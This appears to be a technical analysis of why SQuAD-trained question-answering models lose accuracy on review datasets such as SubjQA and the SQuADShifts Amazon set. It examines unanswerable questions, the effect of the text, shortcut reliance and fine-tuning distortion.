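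The small gap between F1 and exact match also suggests that the SQuAD 2.0 model got most of its points by abstaining. The two scores are always equal on unanswerable questions and differ only when a model's answer overlaps the reference without matching it exactly. The references are about seven words long, so a model that often found roughly the right place would score much higher on F1 than on exact match. The SQuAD 2.0 model scored only 2.1 points higher. Google's BERT-Large scored about 6 points higher on SQuAD 1.1, where references are much shorter and a partial match is less likely.

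The SQuAD 1 result is odd for a different reason. If that model never abstained and 44% of the test questions had answers, an exact match of 34.6 would mean that it reproduced 79% of the long reference answers word for word, which is hard to believe of a model never trained on SubjQA. Its exact match also exceeds 30.5, the best average F1 that Bjerva and colleagues got from models trained only on SQuAD, even though one of those was a BERT four times as deep. The scoring most likely credited it with some abstentions, so the thesis does not cleanly compare a model that never abstains with one that can.

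#### The same pattern across domains

Muttenthaler also gives exact match for each domain. The unanswerable shares in the table come from Ushio and colleagues' counts across all splits of the published dataset, because Muttenthaler doesn't report them by domain for his own copy.

| Domain | Unanswerable, published dataset | Exact match, SQuAD 2.0 model | Exact match, SubjQA model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
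| Movies | 49% | 81.8 | 87.6 | 5.8 |
| Books | 52% | 79.2 | 84.0 | 4.8 |
| Electronics | 46% | 65.5 | 81.0 | 15.6 |
| Groceries | 40% | 52.2 | 74.6 | 22.4 |
| Restaurants | 44% | 42.9 | 71.8 | 28.9 |
| Hotels | 26% | 28.8 | 55.9 | 27.1 |

The SQuAD 2.0 model did best in the domains with the most unanswerable questions and worst in hotels, which have the fewest. Its exact match on movie reviews was 81.8, while one crowdworker on the original SQuAD, scored against other people's answers, reached 77.0. A model with no training on reviews is very unlikely to beat that by copying long opinions word for word, but it could if most of the movie questions in Muttenthaler's test set had no answer. Muttenthaler suggests that the model had seen more questions about movies and books because Wikipedia covers them more than restaurants and hotels. That may have helped a little, but it can't explain a score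 this high.

Training on SubjQA helped least with movies and books and most with restaurants and hotels. One would expect this if the SQuAD 2.0 model already handled most unanswerable questions and the new training mainly taught it to answer the others. If so, training on reviews matters a good deal for answerable questions, and the average over all questions hides that benefit.

The domain figures are useful for ranking but little else, because they don't match the overall figures Muttenthaler reports. Weighted by his test-set sizes, they average 54.8 for the SQuAD 2.0 model and 73.5 for the SubjQA model, but he reports 59.6 and 76.0.

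The same effect appears outside reviews. *Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering* (2023) varied the share of unanswerable training examples in a dataset whose validation questions were mostly unanswerable. Overall F1 rose from 76.9 to 83.1 to 87.3 as that share increased from 20% to 33% to 66%. The two higher scores came from better results on unanswerable questions, while results on answerable ones were worse.

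### How the 62 points divide

The table puts the best SubjQA baseline next to the hypothetical cases, all averaged over the six test sets.

| Case | F1 |
|---|---|
| Top score on SQuAD | 92.9 |
| Answers SubjQA's answerable questions as well as SQuAD's, never abstains | 56.9 |
| Always abstains | 38.7 |
| Finds every answer but marks three words of seven, never abstains | 36.8 |
| Best of the four models on SubjQA | 30.5 |

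One way to divide the drop is to count the effect of unanswerable questions first. A model that kept its SQuAD accuracy but never abstained would fall 36 points, from 92.9 to 56.9. The remaining 26 points would then be due to worse answers on the answerable questions.

The share of the 62-point drop in F1 that comes from unanswerable questions depends on which cause is counted first. If worse answers are counted first, F1 on answerable questions falls from 92.9 to about 50, a loss of 43 points, and adding the unanswerable questions lowers it by another 19. If unanswerable questions are counted first, they account for 36 points. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two effects multiply, since worse answers can lower the score only on questions that have answers.

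The fall from 92.9 to about 50 is the better estimate of how much worse the model answers, but not all of it is due to review text. Some points are lost to short predictions and some to faulty references, which made up 11% of those that Bjerva and colleagues sampled. If that rate holds for the test sets, even a perfect model would lose up to 11 points of F1 on the answerable questions, or about 7 points overall. The rest of the fall combines the effects of unfamiliar text and a different kind of question, because SubjQA changes both at once.

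## How much accuracy is lost when only the text changes?

In SQuADShifts, Miller and colleagues changed the passages and kept everything else as close to SQuAD as possible. On the Amazon reviews, BERT-Large scored about 12 F1 points lower than on SQuAD, and the models they tested scored 17.4 points lower on average.

### Repeating the SQuAD procedure on new text

Miller and colleagues obtained much of the original SQuAD collection code from its creators and ran the same procedure on four kinds of text.

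| Test set | Source of the passages | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | Articles from the list SQuAD drew on, but absent from SQuAD's training and development sets | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times | Articles published in 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of "Home and Kitchen" products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

They used Wikipedia text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that later edits would not matter. For every source, they picked passages whose lengths in characters matched those in SQuAD. They joined some newspaper paragraphs together because these are shorter.

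Miller and colleagues gave crowdworkers the same instructions, interface and time limits as SQuAD's, and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. At least three workers answered each question, as in SQuAD. The process differed in two small ways. Workers were recruited directly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk because the platform SQuAD had used no longer existed, and each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

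This procedure produces short factual questions even when the text is personal. In one New York Times passage, the writer remembers growing up among large families and mentions Robert F. Kennedy's. A worker asked how many kids Kennedy had, and the answer is "11".

To see how well people do, three of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the SQuAD development set. They first practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the references to learn how much detail a SQuAD answer should have. Crowdworkers don't know this because they get no such feedback.

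Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard. Teams had to upload working programs to enter, so the researchers could run each model exactly as submitted. No team had tuned its model to the new questions. Hugging Face now hosts all four test sets under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them with credit.

### Separating the text from overfitting and chance

A lower score on a new test set may not be due to the text. By 2020, teams had been submitting models to the SQuAD leaderboard for almost four years and building on whatever scored well. Some of their progress might have been specific to that test set, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

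Miller and colleagues split the difference between two scores into three parts. They wrote it in terms of error, but it works the same way for F1. Let $S$ be the original test set and $D$ the full population of questions it was drawn from, with $S'$ and $D'$ the same for the new set. If $F$ is a model's score, then

$$F_S-F_{S'}=\underbrace{(F_S-F_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(F_D-F_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(F_{D'}-F_{S'})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

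The adaptivity gap is how much higher the model scores on the familiar test set than on similar questions in general. The distribution gap, which is the one of interest here, is the effect of changing the kind of text. The generalisation gap is the difference in score due to chance in which questions ended up in the new sample. It is small with this many questions, since the 95% confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set are about ±0.6 points.

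The new Wikipedia set has the same kind of text as SQuAD, so its distribution gap should be close to zero, and any sizeable drop would point to overfitting. The average model lost only 1.5 points. A plot of the models' scores on the new test set against their scores on the old one is also almost exactly a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). If teams had overfitted, the later and higher-scoring models would have gained more on the old test set than on the new one, and the plot would flatten out at the top.

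The best models lost slightly more than the weakest. XLNet, which had the top SQuAD score, lost 2.7 points, while AllenNLP BiDAF, an older design with a score of 77.2, lost 0.7. Overfitting could explain this pattern, but it isn't the only possible cause, because the three researchers also lost 2.7 points without having a leaderboard to overfit to. The new reference answers are probably a little noisier than SQuAD's, and wrong references lower the scores of the most accurate models and people the most. When Miller and colleagues removed faulty questions and answers from the new Wikipedia set, the models' scores rose by 0.86 on average.

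The new Wikipedia set is a better baseline than SQuAD for measuring the effect of review text, because it came from the same collection effort as the Amazon set. BERT-Large scored 92.7 on SQuAD, 90.8 on new Wikipedia and 80.8 on Amazon. About 2 points of its 11.9-point loss came from remaking the test, and 10 came from switching to reviews.

### The scores

The table gives F1 for the human baseline and five of the models.

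| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

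Averaged over all the models, scores were 3.8 points lower on the New York Times than on SQuAD, 14.0 lower on Reddit and 17.4 lower on Amazon. A change of text therefore does not always cause a large drop, even when the subjects differ, as they do between a newspaper and an encyclopedia. The drops may have been larger on Reddit and Amazon because ordinary people post there without an editor, while professionals edit newspaper articles, but four sources are too few to establish this.

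People found answers in Amazon reviews almost as accurately as in Wikipedia articles. The human baseline fell 3.0 points from SQuAD to Amazon, but it also fell 2.7 points on new Wikipedia articles, so the switch to reviews accounts for only about 0.3 points. The same switch lowered BERT-Large's score by 10 points and AllenNLP BiDAF's by 20. The three people scored 92.6, 92.4 and 91.2 on Amazon, all above the best SQuAD-trained model's 87.2 on the same reviews.

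Exact match fell further than F1, dropping by an average of 24.8 points on Amazon reviews. BERT-Large's exact match score fell from 86.6 to 66.6. Human exact match also fell, from about 89 to 80, but human F1 fell by only 3 points, so people were usually finding the right place and disagreeing with the reference answers about which words to include. The boundaries of an answer seem to be less clear in a review than in an encyclopedia. Some of the models' loss in exact match must have the same cause, so F1 is the fairer measure of how well they handle reviews.

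XLNet's exact match on the New York Times set was only 50.9, compared with 86.0 for the closely related XLNet-123. Its F1 was 84.4, so its answers usually overlapped with the right ones even when they didn't match exactly. Miller and colleagues found that unusual punctuation characters were not the cause of the low exact match. This looks more like a technical fault in how the program marks the ends of its answers than a difficulty with newspaper text. XLNet had a similar gap on Amazon reviews, with an F1 of 81.7 and an exact match of 53.9, so it is a poor guide to how well the strongest models of the time could handle reviews.

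### What the slope of 1.36 means

A model's SQuAD score predicts its Amazon score fairly well. Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two scores and got a slope of 1.36, with an $R^2$ of 0.89. The average model scored about 84 on SQuAD and 67 on Amazon, so the line is roughly

$$\text{F1}_{\text{Amazon}}\approx1.36\times\text{F1}_{\text{SQuAD}}-48$$

A model that scores 10 points higher than another on SQuAD tends to score 13.6 points higher on the Amazon reviews. The gap between a model's two scores therefore shrinks as models improve, from about 19 points for a model that scores 80 on SQuAD to about 16 for one that scores 90. Progress on Wikipedia questions carried over to reviews, even though it wasn't aimed at them.

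If the line relating models' Amazon scores to their SQuAD scores continued to a perfect 100 on SQuAD, the Amazon score would be 88, still 4 points below the human baseline. People, who score 95.1 on SQuAD, are about 11 points above the line, a difference called effective robustness. Among the models, Delphi, which was trained on six datasets including SQuAD, is also well above the line, with 87.7 on Amazon.

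The slopes for the other sets were 0.92 for new Wikipedia, 1.02 for the New York Times and 1.19 for Reddit.

Whether a slope above 1 suggests that better models are also more robust depends on the scale. Scores can't go above 100, so differences near the top are compressed. Miller and colleagues also plotted the scores on a probit scale, which spreads those differences out. It replaces a score with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{F1}/100)$, the point with that fraction of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. A score of 50 becomes 0, 84 becomes about 1 and 98 becomes about 2.

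| | SQuAD → Amazon, F1 | Drop in F1 | SQuAD → Amazon, probit | Drop in probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 95.1 → 92.1 | 3.0 | 1.65 → 1.41 | 0.24 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 → 80.8 | 11.9 | 1.45 → 0.87 | 0.58 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 → 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.59 |

On this scale, BERT-Large and AllenNLP BiDAF lost the same amount. The slope across all the models becomes 0.95, and the line fits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. BERT-Large was much more accurate than BiDAF on both kinds of text, but there is little sign that it was more robust to the change between them. The human baseline still does far better, with less than half the drop.

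People who use these models will care more about ordinary points, because those determine how many answers are wrong. Even in points, which model suffered more depends on whether the losses are compared by size or by proportion. AllenNLP BiDAF lost more points, as its shortfall from a perfect score grew from 22.8 to 43.8, or 1.9 times. BERT-Large's shortfall grew by a larger factor, from 7.3 to 19.2 points, or 2.6 times, so a developer who expected its Wikipedia error rate to hold would be further off in proportion.

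The line also describes only a general trend. BERT-INDEPENDENT, a BERT-based entry, and Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, an older design, both scored 86.7 on SQuAD, but they scored 71.8 and 66.6 on Amazon, respectively.

### What doesn't explain the loss

Perhaps Amazon reviews simply lead workers to ask more questions of the kinds that models already find hard on Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues tested this idea by reweighting. They sorted the SQuAD development questions into categories, such as types of answer, and computed each model's F1 in each category. They then worked out what the model would score if it kept those F1 values but faced the new test set's mix of categories:

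$$\hat F=\sum_t w'_t\,F_t$$

where $F_t$ is the model's F1 on SQuAD questions of type $t$ and $w'_t$ is that type's share of the new test set.

In their illustration, a model scores 100 when the answer is a noun phrase and 75 when it is a place. If SQuAD's answers were half noun phrases and half places, the model would score 87.5. On a new set with 30% noun phrases and 70% places, it would score 82.5, a drop of 5 points even though its score on each type is unchanged.

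With $w_t$ for a type's share of SQuAD and $F'_t$ for the model's F1 on that type in the new set, the full drop is

$$\sum_t w_tF_t-\sum_t w'_tF'_t=\sum_t(w_t-w'_t)F_t+\sum_t w'_t(F_t-F'_t)$$

The sum containing $w_t-w'_t$ is the part of the accuracy loss due to the changed mix of question types, and reweighting measures it. The rest is the loss on questions of the same type.

**Answer types.** Amazon answers include slightly more adjective phrases than SQuAD's, and New York Times answers include slightly more people. On Reddit, the change in answer types alone would lower scores by 2 to 3 points on average, but the actual drop was 14.0 points. Miller and colleagues show the Amazon results only as a graph, but report that the change in answer types accounts for little of the loss there too.

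**Syntactic divergence** measures how much the grammatical structure of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. The distribution of divergence was similar in every test set, and reweighting by it gave a drop of 1.9 points on Reddit.

**Type of reasoning.** Miller and colleagues labelled 192 questions from each set by hand, with some questions falling into several categories.

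| What the question requires | SQuAD | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a synonym | 39.1% | 36.5% |
| World knowledge to link different wordings | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Matching a different sentence structure | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Combining several sentences | 8.9% | 16.7% |

Reweighting by whether questions need world knowledge or combining sentences accounted for almost none of the drop, even though both come up about twice as often on Amazon. The estimate is rough, because 8.3% of 192 questions is only 16. But the share of questions needing world knowledge rose by 10.5 percentage points, so even a model that went from full marks to zero on all the extra questions would lose 10.5 points, which is less than BERT-Large's total loss and well below the average loss of 17.4.

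**Malformed questions.** Bad questions and answers did not cause the drop in accuracy on Amazon reviews. Miller and colleagues accepted any question on which all three workers gave the same answer, and inspected 1,839 of the other Amazon questions by hand. They threw out 46 questions and deleted faulty answers from another 282. On the 6,471 questions in the cleaned set, the models scored 0.09 points lower on average than they had before the cleaning.

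The Amazon passages are as long as SQuAD's in characters but contain slightly more words. Reweighting by the number of words or sentences didn't explain the drop either.

Models lost proportionally less accuracy on the new text when all the workers gave the same answer to a question than when the workers disagreed. Disagreement is a sign that a question is difficult or ambiguous, so unfamiliar text seems to reduce accuracy most on such questions. This pattern does little to explain why the loss occurs.

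Most of the drop therefore remains when questions of the same type are compared. For example, models were worse at picking out a noun phrase from a review than from a Wikipedia paragraph. The categories are broad, so Amazon questions could still be harder than Wikipedia questions in the same category in some unlabelled way. If so, they were harder only for models, since humans scored almost the same on Amazon as on new Wikipedia.

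### Why 12 points here and 62 on SubjQA?

BERT-Large scored 11.9 points lower on Amazon reviews than on SQuAD, while the best model that Bjerva and colleagues tested without further training scored 62 points lower on SubjQA than on SQuAD. The two models had almost identical SQuAD scores, and both the Amazon and SubjQA test sets consist of customer reviews.

| | SQuADShifts, Amazon | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
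| F1 on SQuAD | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| F1 on reviews | 80.8 | 30.5 |
| Reviews | Home and kitchen products | Six kinds of product and service |
| Question writer had seen the review | Yes | Usually a different review |
| Typical question | Short and factual | Asks for an opinion |
| Average answer length | 18 characters | 49 to 83 characters, depending on domain |
| Questions with no answer | None | More than a third |

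Review text can't be the main reason for the SubjQA result, because even AllenNLP BiDAF scored 56.2 on Amazon reviews, nearly 26 points above the best SubjQA score.

Unanswerable questions explain part of the difference. Without them, the loss on SubjQA was about 43 points, assuming that the best model never abstained. The 10 to 12 points that BERT-Large lost on Amazon would be about a quarter of that. The other 30 or so points would come from what SubjQA changes besides the text: indirect questions about opinions, and reference answers that are longer and sometimes wrong.

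This subtraction gives only a rough estimate. Hotel and film reviews may be harder to read than reviews of kitchen goods, and SubjQA's reviews are often long, whereas Miller and colleagues matched the length of theirs to SQuAD paragraphs. The causes may also make each other worse. A model that can handle an unfamiliar writing style when the question repeats the reviewer's words may fail when it must also infer the answer.

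### How far the result carries

Miller and colleagues measured the combined effect of new text and the questions it naturally prompts under SQuAD's rules. They attribute the drop purely to the source text, which is slightly too strong because the questions change somewhat with the passages. For someone deciding whether to trust a SQuAD-trained model on reviews, their result is still much closer to the effect of text alone than anything SubjQA can provide.

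All the reviews come from one Amazon category. A person reviewing a blender mentions sizes, materials and how long it lasted, which suit factual questions. Reviews of restaurants or novels may contain fewer such facts, and the accuracy loss on them could be larger or smaller. Matching passage lengths to SQuAD also excluded many one-line and very long reviews, which a real system would have to handle.

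The question style matters more, because a worker with the review at hand will tend to borrow its vocabulary and ask about its facts, whereas a shopper may just want to know whether the product is any good. Every question in SQuADShifts has an answer, so the test also doesn't measure whether a model would notice when a review doesn't contain one. The 12-point loss is best read as BERT-Large's loss when the questions are as familiar as they can be, and the loss would probably be larger on questions from a shop's own customers.

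The human baseline is also imperfect, because it comes from three researchers who knew the study's purpose and had practised the answer format. Their 95.1 on SQuAD is about 8 points above the crowdworker score that Rajpurkar and his co-authors reported for the original test set, so it represents careful experts more than typical readers. That seems a fair standard for models trained on the same format. Their expertise also affects the drop between test sets less than the scores themselves, because the same three people answered every test set. But one of them lost 4.4 points between SQuAD and Amazon and another only 2.3, and with about 1,000 questions each, the margins of error are over a point either way. People may therefore lose a little more on reviews than the 0.3-point difference from the new Wikipedia test set suggests, though far less than the 10 points that BERT-Large lost.

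## What do models learn from Wikipedia questions that fails on reviews?

A model fine-tuned on SQuAD learns patterns that suit SQuAD's questions. Experiments have shown that such models favour text near words that also appear in the question, and that they do worse when an answer has an unusual length. None of these experiments used reviews, so the claim that these patterns cause the losses on reviews is only an inference, though a reasonable one for SubjQA. The evidence is weaker for two other explanations, that fine-tuning damages what a model learned earlier and that models cannot handle opinions.

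### Large losses without reviews

SQuAD-trained models also do badly on questions unrelated to reviews. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on four other datasets, leaving out unanswerable questions. They also trained one BERT jointly on all five datasets and two tasks that compare pairs of sentences. The table gives F1 scores.

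| Test questions | BERT trained on SQuAD | BERT trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, web pages) | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC (a dialogue about a Wikipedia article) | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL (who did what in a sentence) | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE (relations between things) | 55.3 | 88.2 |

The SQuAD-trained model scored 51 points lower on TriviaQA, although those questions ask for facts and all have answers. Like SubjQA's questions, TriviaQA's don't borrow their wording from the page, because trivia enthusiasts wrote them before the dataset's creators looked for pages with the answers. The TriviaQA score comes from only 300 questions and could be off by about 5 points, but that is small compared with the 51-point gap.

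The BERT model trained on all the datasets scored twice as high on TriviaQA as the first model and only a point lower on SQuAD. The network can therefore handle both kinds of question, and the first model's low TriviaQA score is due to its training data.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each of five datasets and tested every model on all five. They did not remove unanswerable questions.

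| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Some of these datasets are harder than others, so the fairest comparison on each one is between the SQuAD model and a model trained on that dataset. The SQuAD model scores 12 points lower on TriviaQA, 13 on QuAC, 19 on NewsQA and 25 on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. NewsQA uses CNN articles, but the others all use Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD does, so a change in how people ask questions can lower scores even when the source of the text stays the same.

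Sen and Saffari suggest that SQuAD is an easier test than QuAC, because models trained on other datasets score up to 53.5 on it. But those models may have got much of their score by abstaining, since half of the SQuAD 2.0 questions used here are unanswerable and a program that never answers would score 50.1.

### Looking near the question's words

To find out what makes a question easy, Sen and Saffari measured how many of its words also occur in the passage:

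$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{question words that also occur in the passage}}{\text{all words in the question}}$$

The SubjQA question "How small was the hotel bathroom?" shares three of its six words with the phrase "Bathroom on the small side", an overlap of 0.5. "Does the restaurant have a romantic vibe?" shares only one of its seven words, "a", with "Amazing selection of wines, perfect for a date night", an overlap of 0.14. Both figures would probably be higher if measured over whole reviews, since a long review contains most of the common words.

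When an answerable question shared more words with its passage, more of the five models got it right. This alone is weak evidence that the models relied on shared words, because a question that repeats the passage is probably easier for anyone. The unanswerable questions provide better evidence, because fewer models correctly abstained when the overlap was higher. The shared words seem to have led models to answer instead.

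*Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this kind of error. A passage about an electronics distributor says that suppliers "get access to a broad range of customers by using Avnet" without investing much in sales and engineering. The question repeats the words about access to customers and asks what this will prevent. A fine-tuned SpanBERT answered "using Avnet", which comes straight after the repeated words. The correct answer, "investment in sales and engineering", comes later in the passage.

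Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, measured this habit and four others in SQuAD-trained models. For each one, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut would solve and those that it wouldn't. They then compared exact match on the two groups:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{A_{\text{works}}-A_{\text{fails}}}{A_{\text{works}}}$$

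A drop of 11.6%, for example, would take a model from a score of 85 where the shortcut works to about 75 where it fails. The published figures are minimum estimates.

| What the shortcut assumes about the answer | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| It has a particular length | 16.8% | 12.1% |
| It is close to words from the question | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| It contains the first name or other entity of the type asked for | 3.7% | 1.3% |
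| It contains an uncommon word from the question | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| It contains any word from the question | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The models depend much more on an answer being near the question's words than on the answer containing those words. RoBERTa-Large, a stronger model, depends on nearness less than half as much as BERT-Base. But these comparisons are between different questions, and questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons.

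A model that looks for answers near words from the question should struggle with a question about a romantic restaurant when the answer is "perfect for a date night", because no informative word from the question appears nearby. If the reviewer mentions the restaurant in a sentence about parking, the model may pick its answer from that sentence instead. Few SubjQA answers can be found by matching words, so reliance on nearby words is a likely cause of the low SubjQA scores. Measuring its effect would require comparing scores on SubjQA questions that share many words with the text around the answer and questions that share few.

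It is a weaker explanation for the loss on SQuADShifts, where Miller and colleagues had workers write each question with the review in front of them.

A low score on a new dataset doesn't show that shortcuts caused it, either. Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten models by how little they relied on shortcuts and compared that ranking with the models' accuracy rankings on several datasets. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.70 for accuracy on SQuAD but only 0.09 for Natural Questions. They also found that models trained on TriviaQA relied on these shortcuts about five times as much as a SQuAD-trained model, so the problem is not limited to training on SQuAD.

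### How much of the input does a model need?

Sen and Saffari also altered the test questions and passages to see how their SQuAD 2.0 model coped.

| Change to the test | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6 |
| Put the passage's sentences in random order | 70.5 |
| Add "really", "definitely" or "actually" to the question | 69.5 |
| Keep only the first half of the question | 36.4 |
| Keep only the first word of the question | 22.8 |
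| Remove the question | 49.5 |

The last result is less alarming than it looks, because the model probably abstained most of the time, which is the right thing to do when there is no question. It scored 49.5 without seeing any question, which is 65% of its original score but just below the 50.1 that a program would get by never answering. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise from 22.8 mainly to unanswerable questions.

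The first-word test is more informative. If the model got all its 22.8 points from answerable questions, its F1 on those questions would be about 46, compared with 78.5 with the full question. So it could find some answers from "who" or "when" alone, but it did at most a little over half as well as with the full question.

A model can also answer correctly from incomplete input by inferring the missing part. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, accounts for this by having large language models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. Sen and Saffari had no such check, though a BERT model that marks answer spans is much less likely than a modern language model to reconstruct a question.

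In another test, they replaced the answers to some answerable training questions with random text from the same passage. With half of the answers replaced, F1 on answerable questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9, and with 90% replaced it was still 32.1. They take this as a sign that some questions need no reading comprehension. A simpler explanation is that a pretrained model may have learned a fair amount from the correct answers that remained. SQuAD 2.0 has about 87,000 answerable training questions, so nearly 9,000 correct answers were left even with 90% replaced, and the random answers had no consistent pattern for the model to learn instead.

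Adding a word like "really" to a question lowered the score by 6 points, even though the meaning stayed the same. A model this sensitive to wording may well have trouble with customers' questions, which are often less tidy than those written by paid workers.

Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by only 5 points, so the model doesn't depend much on where in the passage an answer usually is. This is a little surprising because *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that position was the easiest of three shortcuts to learn on SQuAD 1.1, except for RoBERTa. It compared the shortcuts on subsets of training data where only one of them worked, and measured how many bits it takes to transmit the answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. Fewer bits mean an easier task. A model can evidently learn position very easily from a biased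 sample without relying on it much after training on ordinary SQuAD, so position is unlikely to explain the loss on reviews.

### Expecting a name, a date or a number

SQuAD's questions often indicate what type of answer to look for. Sen and Saffari wrote a program that returns the first person in the passage if the question starts with "who", the first date for "when", the first location for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". It scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD 2.0. A program that always returned the first person scored 26.7, which is suspiciously high, since most answers aren't people. If it returned nothing when a passage named nobody, it would have got many of the unanswerable questions right, and the same effect may account for part of the 30.0.

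These programs show that the shortcut exists in the data, and the drops that Štefánik and colleagues measured show that trained models use it to some extent. Relying on the first entity of the right type made a difference of only 3.7% for BERT-Base. Answer length made the largest difference, 16.8%, but some of that may be due to scoring, because longer answers are harder to match word for word.

Neither habit helps much on SubjQA. The program has no rule for "how", the first word of most SubjQA questions. In SQuAD, a question starting with "how" may ask for a number, as "how many" does, but "How was the plot of the movie?" doesn't indicate what type of phrase to look for. Most SubjQA answers are full clauses, which are rare as SQuAD answers, so a model may select a name or a short noun phrase instead of the clause that states the opinion.

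We don't know whether this happens often, because Bjerva and colleagues didn't report what types of phrase their SQuAD-trained models picked. On the Amazon reviews in SQuADShifts, where answers are as short as SQuAD's, the mix of answer types explained little of the drop in performance.

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 may also learn to treat negation as a sign that a question has no answer. Sen and Saffari negated test questions, for example by changing "was" to "wasn't", and checked whether models still gave the original answer. The SQuAD model did so less than 3% of the time, compared with between 48% and 94% for the other four models. This low rate may not reflect an understanding of negation, because 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. The model could do well by abstaining when it sees these words. If a customer asks why a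 lid doesn't close, the model may give no answer even when a review explains the problem.

### Does fine-tuning damage what the model already knew?

BERT computes vectors, called features, for each token. Even before fine-tuning, these features may contain much of the information needed to understand reviews. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changes them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this can make a model worse on unfamiliar data even as it improves on familiar data.

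They analysed a simple model in which a matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and a vector $v$, the head, turns the features into a prediction, $\hat y=v^{\top}Bx$. In BERT, the start and end vectors play the part of the head. With the training inputs as rows of $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$, training follows the gradient of the squared error:

$$\nabla_B L=2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

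Suppose the training inputs have no component along a direction $u$, so $Xu=0$. The gradient with respect to $B$, multiplied by $u$, is then also zero, so training leaves $Bu$ at its pretrained value while the rest of $B$ changes. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose the correct rule is $y=2x_1+2x_2$, the pretrained feature is $x_1+x_2$, which only needs doubling, and $x_2$ is zero in all the training examples. Linear probing, which trains only the head's weight $v$, learns $v=2$, and the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$, in very small steps, adjusts $v$ and the weight on $x_1$ together, ending with $v$ at about 1.25 and a feature of about $1.60x_1+x_2$. Predictions on the training data are perfect, since $1.25\times1.60=2$, but for a new input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the model predicts 1.25 instead of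 2.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head alone first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, the head would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so no error would remain and the feature would not change.

They tested the idea on ten changes between sets of images, such as from drawings to photographs.

| Training method | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on unfamiliar images |
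|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

This is strong evidence for images, although real networks don't fit the theory neatly. On one set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as far as those of familiar ones (0.0167 versus 0.0188 on average).

The most direct test of feature damage in question answering comes from Niu and colleagues, who trained the head first and then the whole model. With RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, this raised F1 by 0.35 on NewsQA and by 0.02 on CausalQA, a set of questions about causes and effects. With BART, which generates its answers, F1 fell by 0.4 on NewsQA and rose by 6.3 on CausalQA. If feature damage were a major cause of RoBERTa's losses, its gains would probably have been larger. The test isn't conclusive, because a head trained on frozen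 features may be poor at locating exact spans, and starting from such a head would protect the features less.

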